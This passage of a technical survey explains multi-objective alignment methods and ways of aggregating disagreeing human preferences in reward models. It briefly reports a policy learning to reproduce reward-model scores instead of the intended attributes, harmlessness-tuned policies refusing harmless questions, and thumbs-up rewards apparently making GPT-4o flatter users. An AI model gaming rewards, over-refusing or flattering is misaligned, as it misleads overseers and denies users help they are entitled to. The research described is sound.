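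With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, an answer graded 8 for helpfulness and 9 for verbosity scores 1.0, and loses to a shorter answer graded 7 and 3, which scores 3.8. The longer answer wins if all the weight is on helpfulness. During training, the language model writes several answers to a prompt that includes randomly chosen weights, a reward model grades them, and the language model trains on the answer with the best weighted score. This repeats with the updated model. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral this way and report that users could control the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity while the model stayed competitive with DPO.

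### Combining predictions at each token

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions as they write. The formula for the optimal policy explains the idea. If specialist $k$ is optimal for reward $r_k$, then for weights that add up to 1,

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)/\beta}.$$

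The right side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum, so multiplying the specialists' probabilities in this way would reproduce that policy without further training, provided the specialists share the same reference model and value of $\beta$.

Suppose one specialist gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1 as the next word, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the method multiplies the square roots of the two specialists' probabilities for each word. This gives $\sqrt{0.18}$ for "Sure" and $\sqrt{0.08}$ for "Sorry", which become 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. Rescaling at every token isn't the same as rescaling over whole answers, so the method only approximates the optimal policy. The models also need the same vocabulary.

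The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Training | Models to store | Cost of generating an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | One reinforcement-learning run per weighting | One per weighting | One model |
| MODPO | One cheaper run per weighting, plus reward models | One per weighting | One model |
| Parameter averaging | One run per reward | One per reward | One model, after averaging |
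| Rewards-in-Context | Several rounds of fine-tuning | One | One model, slightly longer prompt |
| Directional Preference Alignment | Repeated sampling and fine-tuning | One | One model, slightly longer prompt |
| Combining predictions | One run per reward | One per reward | Every specialist at every token |

In Rame and colleagues' captioning test, combining models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but running two models doubled the computation needed for each answer.

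### Do weighted sums miss balanced policies?

Most of these methods rely on weighted sums, which can't select some balanced answers. For example, if three answers to a prompt score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two attributes, no weights select the middle one.

A policy, however, can vary its answers. If it gives the first answer half the time and the third answer the other half, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle answer on both attributes. The middle answer is therefore not on the Pareto front of average rewards, so it is correct that maximizing a weighted sum never selects it.

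This holds generally because average rewards are linear in the policy. If $J(\pi)$ is the list of a policy's average rewards, then using $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise gives

$$J\big(p\,\pi_1 + (1-p)\,\pi_2\big) = p\,J(\pi_1) + (1-p)\,J(\pi_2).$$

If the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, the set of achievable averages includes the whole straight line between any two of its points. The set is therefore convex, so every point on its front, including those reached by balanced policies, maximises some weighted sum.

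Adjusting the weights may still give poor control over the trade-off. With equal weights in the example, every mixture of the first and third answers scores 0.5, so always giving the first is as good as alternating. Adding a KL penalty makes a single policy optimal. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, that policy gives them 42%, 16% and 42% of the time and averages about 0.48 on both attributes. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 moves the averages to 0.83 and 0.15. Evenly spaced weights can therefore produce trade-offs that cluster near the extremes.

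The argument also assumes that a network can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent separately, but a real network may be unable to. This would leave dents in the trade-off frontier, and training on weighted sums of the rewards would miss the policies there. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) calls convexity an idealisation for any single network. A developer could fill a dent by storing two policies and picking one at random for each request.

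Mixing the first and third answers would fix the averages, but each user would still get one extreme or the other. Requiring every answer to be balanced is a different goal, and one way to express it is to count only the lower of an answer's two scores. The mixture then gets 0 every time, and the middle answer gets 0.4. No weighting of the original scores would lead training to the middle answer, but using the lower score as the reward would. The log-sigmoid reward of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues works similarly.

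### Measuring a front

Hypervolume is the area (or volume, with more than two attributes) that a front dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. From (0, 0), the points (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) together dominate an area of 6. Without the middle point, the area falls to 5. A larger area usually means better and more varied policies, but the area also depends on the reference point and the range of the scores.

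Hypervolume doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for. Suppose the three points come from the requests "all helpfulness", "equal" and "all harmlessness". Weighting each result by its request gives scores of 3, 2 and 3. If the model swapped its results for the two extreme requests, the hypervolume would stay at 6, but the scores would fall to 1, 2 and 1.

Researchers therefore also report the average of these weighted scores, called the inner product, and the lowest one, called the minimum scalarised return. The preference gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. A small gap can be misleading, since a model that ignored every request and always scored (1, 1) would have a gap of zero. The minimum can also be misleading, because adding a constant to one reward model's scores can change which request has the lowest weighted score, even though it doesn't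 change the predicted preferences under Bradley–Terry.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) also measures how widely the points spread and how well the model complies with the requested weights.

### MAESTRO and its rivals

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their own method, MAESTRO, trains one model with PPO on prompts that begin with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The main new idea in MAESTRO is to choose which weightings to train on. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour the extremes, the middle or neither. At each step, MAESTRO shifts the distribution towards weightings for which the current policy scores badly, then trains the policy on new draws.

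The best fixed distribution of weightings can depend on the pair of attributes. Of the three distributions the researchers tried, the one concentrated on balanced weightings was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

The comparison also included two other methods. Bone Soups trains its specialists on mixtures of the rewards, such as 70–30, before averaging them. Panacea builds the weights into extra layers of one model and trains on a fixed distribution of weightings. This table gives the hypervolume and the lowest weighted score for two pairs of attributes on BeaverTails prompts and one on summaries of Reddit posts, averaged over five random seeds:

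| Method | Harmless–helpful: area | Lowest | Humour–helpful: area | Lowest | Summary quality–faithfulness: area | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

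MAESTRO led on both BeaverTails pairs, where it also had the best inner product and the smallest preference gap. For summaries, Bone Soups had the highest minimum score, Rewards-in-Context had the smallest preference gap, and Panacea had the best inner product. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in area was far smaller than the variation between MAESTRO's runs.

The two summarisation rewards conflicted less than the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards. On untuned answers to BeaverTails prompts, the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked two answers in the same order only 26% of the time, so improving one attribute usually hurt the other. The summarisation reward models ranked two summaries in the same order 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the rewards were unrelated. Training on difficult weightings helps little if no weighting is much harder than the rest.

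Training MAESTRO for harmlessness and helpfulness took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.5 to 20.4 for the other methods in the table and a total of 101.9 for 11 separate runs. MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded the front from the separate runs, which is surprising because each of those runs trained a model for a single weighting. The separate runs had probably not reached the best policies for their weightings, so their front is not an upper limit.

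The comparison may favour MAESTRO in some ways. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild Panacea, and they left out a step of Bone Soups because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Bone Soups was also sensitive to the mixture used to train its specialists, and its front collapsed at 60–40, the mixture its original paper recommended.

### How much the scores can show

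The reward models used to train the policies also produced the scores in the table, so a policy could have scored well by exploiting their mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, which suggests that Rewards-in-Context had learned to reproduce the original models' scores more than the attributes those scores were meant to measure.

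The check also exposed a fault in the harmlessness model used for HH-RLHF prompts. When set to prioritise harmlessness, policies refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them, so part of the apparent movement along the front was over-refusal.

Many papers share the same narrow tests. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) follows the protocol of *Rewards-in-Context*, including its HH-RLHF prompts and reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. *Beyond Compromise* covers the same three attributes and adds a judge model. Most policies in the main experiments have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

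Jang and colleagues compared Personalized Soups with a single model trained by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's preferences in the prompt. On 50 prompts, leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups 53% of the time, while 24 crowdworkers preferred it 44% of the time. When people judged, the prompted model also had the best average result against the other methods. The researchers had used the same 50 prompts to choose which version of each policy to keep, so the results on new prompts could differ.

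### Preparing a model for a choice of answers

A policy doesn't have to make every answer a compromise if users can choose among several. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for best-of-$n$ sampling, where different users may pick answers by different criteria.

In their example, an answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are $1-y^2$ and $1-(1-y)^2$. The best single answer for equal weights is 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both. If each user will see two answers and keep the one they prefer, the best policy picks numbers uniformly at random. A user who cares about only one of the rewards then gets 0.83 on average, compared with 0.67 if the same policy gives them only one answer.

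The goal is now non-linear in the policy. The value of an answer depends on which other answers the policy is likely to produce, so a fixed reward per answer can't express it. At each step, the researchers' version of GRPO estimates how much the goal would improve if an answer became slightly more likely, and uses that estimate as the answer's reward. In a test with one reward for answers near 50 tokens and another for answers near 150, ordinary GRPO on the average reward produced medium-length answers, while the new method produced both short and long ones.

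They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used larger reward models to evaluate it. The new method reached a better front than ordinary training on the weighted sum when there were four answers to choose from, but not when there was only one, as expected from the example. A developer therefore has to generate four answers to every request to get the benefit, but users who pick the answer themselves never have to state their weights.

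## When people disagree about what is better

A person who wants answers to be both thorough and short can use weights to set how much extra length a little more detail is worth. But when many people share a model, they may weigh the two attributes differently or disagree about what counts as thorough. If one person puts 90% of the weight on brevity and another puts 10%, the average of 50% doesn't match what either of them wants.

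The same mathematics often applies to disagreements between people and conflicts between attributes. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each attribute as a voter that compares answers by its own standard. But outvoting people can be unfair to them, so it needs a justification that letting helpfulness outweigh brevity does not.

### What a pooled score does

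Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry score to each answer, as if a single person had made every choice. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
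| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet the pooled score ranks B first. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but only 40% do.

This happens because the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank answers by their average win rates. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that pooled scores therefore rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

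The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. If people instead saw only pairs that included A, the fitted model would score A 0.41 above both B and C, even though people's preferences were the same.

B isn't an unreasonable winner, since it is everyone's first or second choice and 40% of people rank A last. Whether it is the better answer depends on how strongly people feel. Here are two ways the groups might value the answers, from 0 to 1, that produce exactly the same rankings:

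| Case | 60% group: A, B, C | 40% group: A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Strong majority | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value from comparisons like these. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has customers who mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. Pooling does recover the right order in some cases, such as when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer.

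Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

### How much people disagree

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject. On average, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about the importance of value alignment, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

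The ranking of the models depended on who was asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. In the representative US sample, people picked even the most popular model's answer as their favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it beside other models' answers.

That figure reflects more than disagreement, because participants wrote their own prompts and a popular model could lose if it was weak on a particular topic. But people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

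Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the model they chose tended to suit the US population slightly better on average than one chosen by a representative group, but it suited non-white participants worse.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) controlled the choices more tightly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The four included one answer from each end of a scale of values and one balanced answer. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from economic and physical security to self-expression.

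Most people's average choices were near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers in each of the four corners. The English answers of 21 language models were almost all in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of people's scores. Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two scales.

This uniformity makes it hard for models to learn differing preferences. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values, using a GPT-4o-based judge to label the preferred answers. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals little more often than chance, even when the answers came from 21 models.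 Models trained on the diverse answers won about 70–90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single prompt. Most earlier datasets, including PRISM, have only one annotator per prompt.

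### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is for the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will choose A. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. An answer that divides people can thus have a high mean and a wide spread.

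They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, without telling the reward model which comparisons concerned helpfulness and which concerned harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. A distributional model did so on 13.4% when it judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its possible scores, which is close to the worst plausible score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The gain came from using the 1st percentile, since the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of jailbreak prompts when it used average scores.

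The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values. A wide distribution also shows that an answer is contested, but not who objects or why.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learns a separate reward for each group of people and trains the policy for whichever group it serves worst:

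$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The method infers groups from people's choices, so nobody has to say which group they belong to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on data from the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

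Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy on the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

Policies trained on the single reward showed the same pattern. With the 10-to-1 split, the policy beat the original model 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF scored 57.5% and 60.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance. Real groups are also unlikely to separate as cleanly as simulated ones.

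The method must also compare rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer's choice of zero point can determine which group counts as worst off. The rule also doesn't account for group size, so it would impose a large loss on 99% of people to prevent a slightly larger one for the other 1%.

### Making answers compete

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give up scores for individual answers. They train a preference model that reads two answers and predicts how many people would prefer each. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy:

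$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium. The approach can handle a majority cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent, and no set of scores can represent it.

In Munos and colleagues' example, three kinds of people are about equally common, and each of three answers beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one by about two to one. The average win rates are nearly tied, so a tiny change in the population can change which answer scores highest, and RLHF without a KL penalty would always give that answer. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and a tiny change in the population changes those proportions only slightly.

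But Nash learning doesn't generally protect minorities. In the 60–40 example, a majority prefers A to every other answer, so the Nash policy always answers A, which 40% of people like least. It mixes answers only when no answer has majority support against all the others. Training the equilibrium policy can also be unstable, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a more stable algorithm.

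### Which voting principles pooled scores break

Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's preferences, and judges them by conditions called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices on every pair form a consistent ranking, the scores should follow it.

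The 60–40 example violates majority consistency, because B has the highest pooled score even though the majority ranks the answers A, B, C. Pareto optimality still holds when every answer can have any score, but Ge and colleagues prove that it can fail when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer.

A small example based on Hollender and Kraiczy's proof shows how. Suppose every answer has two features, helpfulness and harmlessness. Two thirds of the labels reward the more helpful answer and one third the more harmless:

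| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Best-fitting linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, very slightly improved | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Risky | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.53 |
| Riskier | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.87 |

The best-fitting reward is roughly *minus* helpfulness *minus* harmlessness. The risky answers should score higher because most labels favour them, and these weights happen to give them almost exactly the scores that best fit the labels. The improved answer is better than the plain one on both attributes but gets a lower reward. The two answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

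Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks, can fail in the same way. Linear rewards do satisfy Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, in which the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more varied pairs of answers to compare.

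These proofs show that violations are possible, but not that they are common. The linear results also assume fixed features, whereas a large reward model learns its own. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides some practical evidence. Its method penalises a linear reward for breaking the axioms, and on one real dataset it produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

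Ge and colleagues also designed a linear rule that satisfies both axioms, but no rule can satisfy every reasonable axiom. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. The theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's views of those two, and avoid giving one person all the power.

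### How much welfare pooling can lose

Another way to judge a rule is by how well off it leaves people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to that of the policy the method produces. In the strong-majority case above, pooling picks B, which is worth 0.46, while A is worth 0.92, so the ratio is 2. In the mild-majority case, Nash learning picks A, and the ratio is about 1.6.

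Their model assumes that each person values answers between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_A - u_B))$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. The bound rises because noise carries information. When choices are noisy, a lopsided vote suggests a strong preference, but perfectly reliable choices look the same whether people care a lot or a little.

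Nash learning matches this lower bound. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high, even with no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, and some researchers are more optimistic. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a 2026 follow-up whose title describes RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

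### Learning one person's preferences

All these methods give everyone the same policy. A personalised reward model avoids some of the conflict by scoring the same answer differently for different people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A pooled reward scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

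Training a separate reward model for each person would take far too many comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a cheaper approach called LoRe. It learns a few reward directions that all users share, then gives each user $u$ a short list of weights $w_u$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two answers' internal representations and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, the probability that the user prefers the first answer is

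$$\sigma(\Delta^\top V w_u).$$

Suppose the directions correspond to brevity and warmth, and one answer is 2 points briefer while the other is 2 points warmer. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the briefer answer's reward is 1.2 higher, so the user chooses it 77% of the time. A user with the weights swapped chooses it 23% of the time. Adapting to a new user only requires learning the weights.

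A few comparisons may still give only a rough estimate of a user's weights. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fitted weights on five rewards for simulated users of an image generator. The fitted and true weights had cosine similarities of about 0.87 to 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. An estimate can score high on this measure even when individual weights are far off. If a user cared equally about all five rewards, an estimate of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.88. Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones.

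Developers can instead personalise by group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to, even if they overlap. With enough data, every group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer has to choose the groups beforehand, and grouping helps most when the members of each group want similar things.

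### Disagreement about what "harmless" means

Using personal weights on named attributes assumes that people agree about the scores. If user $u$'s reward is $\sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$, users can weight harmlessness differently, but they all share one harmlessness score. Suppose a teenager asks about contraception. One parent thinks a frank answer is harmful and would score it −1, while another thinks withholding the information is harmful and would score the frank answer +1. If the shared score is their average, 0, changing the weight on harmlessness doesn't change the answer's reward for either parent.

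Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who interpret instructions differently may be labelling for different objectives. A developer can reduce this problem by splitting the attribute. With separate scores for "gives accurate medical information" and "defers to parents", the two parents could express their disagreement as different weights. DeepMind's raters for Sparrow agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general, which supports this approach. LoRe's directions don't depend on names, so they could also capture such a split, but only if the training data contains answers that differ in this way.

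Finer attributes don't decide whose definition should apply when one policy serves everyone. They only make the disagreement visible.

### The case for and against personalisation

Brodkey and colleagues give the simplest argument for personalisation. If half of users value only the first of two answers and the other half value only the second, any policy that treats everyone alike averages a value of 0.5. A policy that gives each user the answer they value averages 1. No method of combining preferences can close that gap, because the loss comes from giving everyone the same thing. The argument is strongest for attributes such as length, tone and reading level, where one user's choice has little effect on others.

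The case for using each user's own weights is much weaker when an answer affects other people. A user who wants help with a weapon may give a harmful answer the highest score, and the potential victims have no say in that user's weights. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, for example when they want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. A reward based on one user's choices could also train the model to flatter that user, as the thumbs-up reward appears to have done with GPT-4o.

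Personalising by group also risks stereotyping, since people within a country or religion often disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists unstable over-personalisation and targeted manipulation of models for particular subgroups among the field's unsolved problems.

A developer could let users adjust style while keeping common limits on harm to others. This would preserve most of the benefit in Brodkey and colleagues' example for matters of taste. But someone has to decide which attributes users may change, and people with different values will decide differently.
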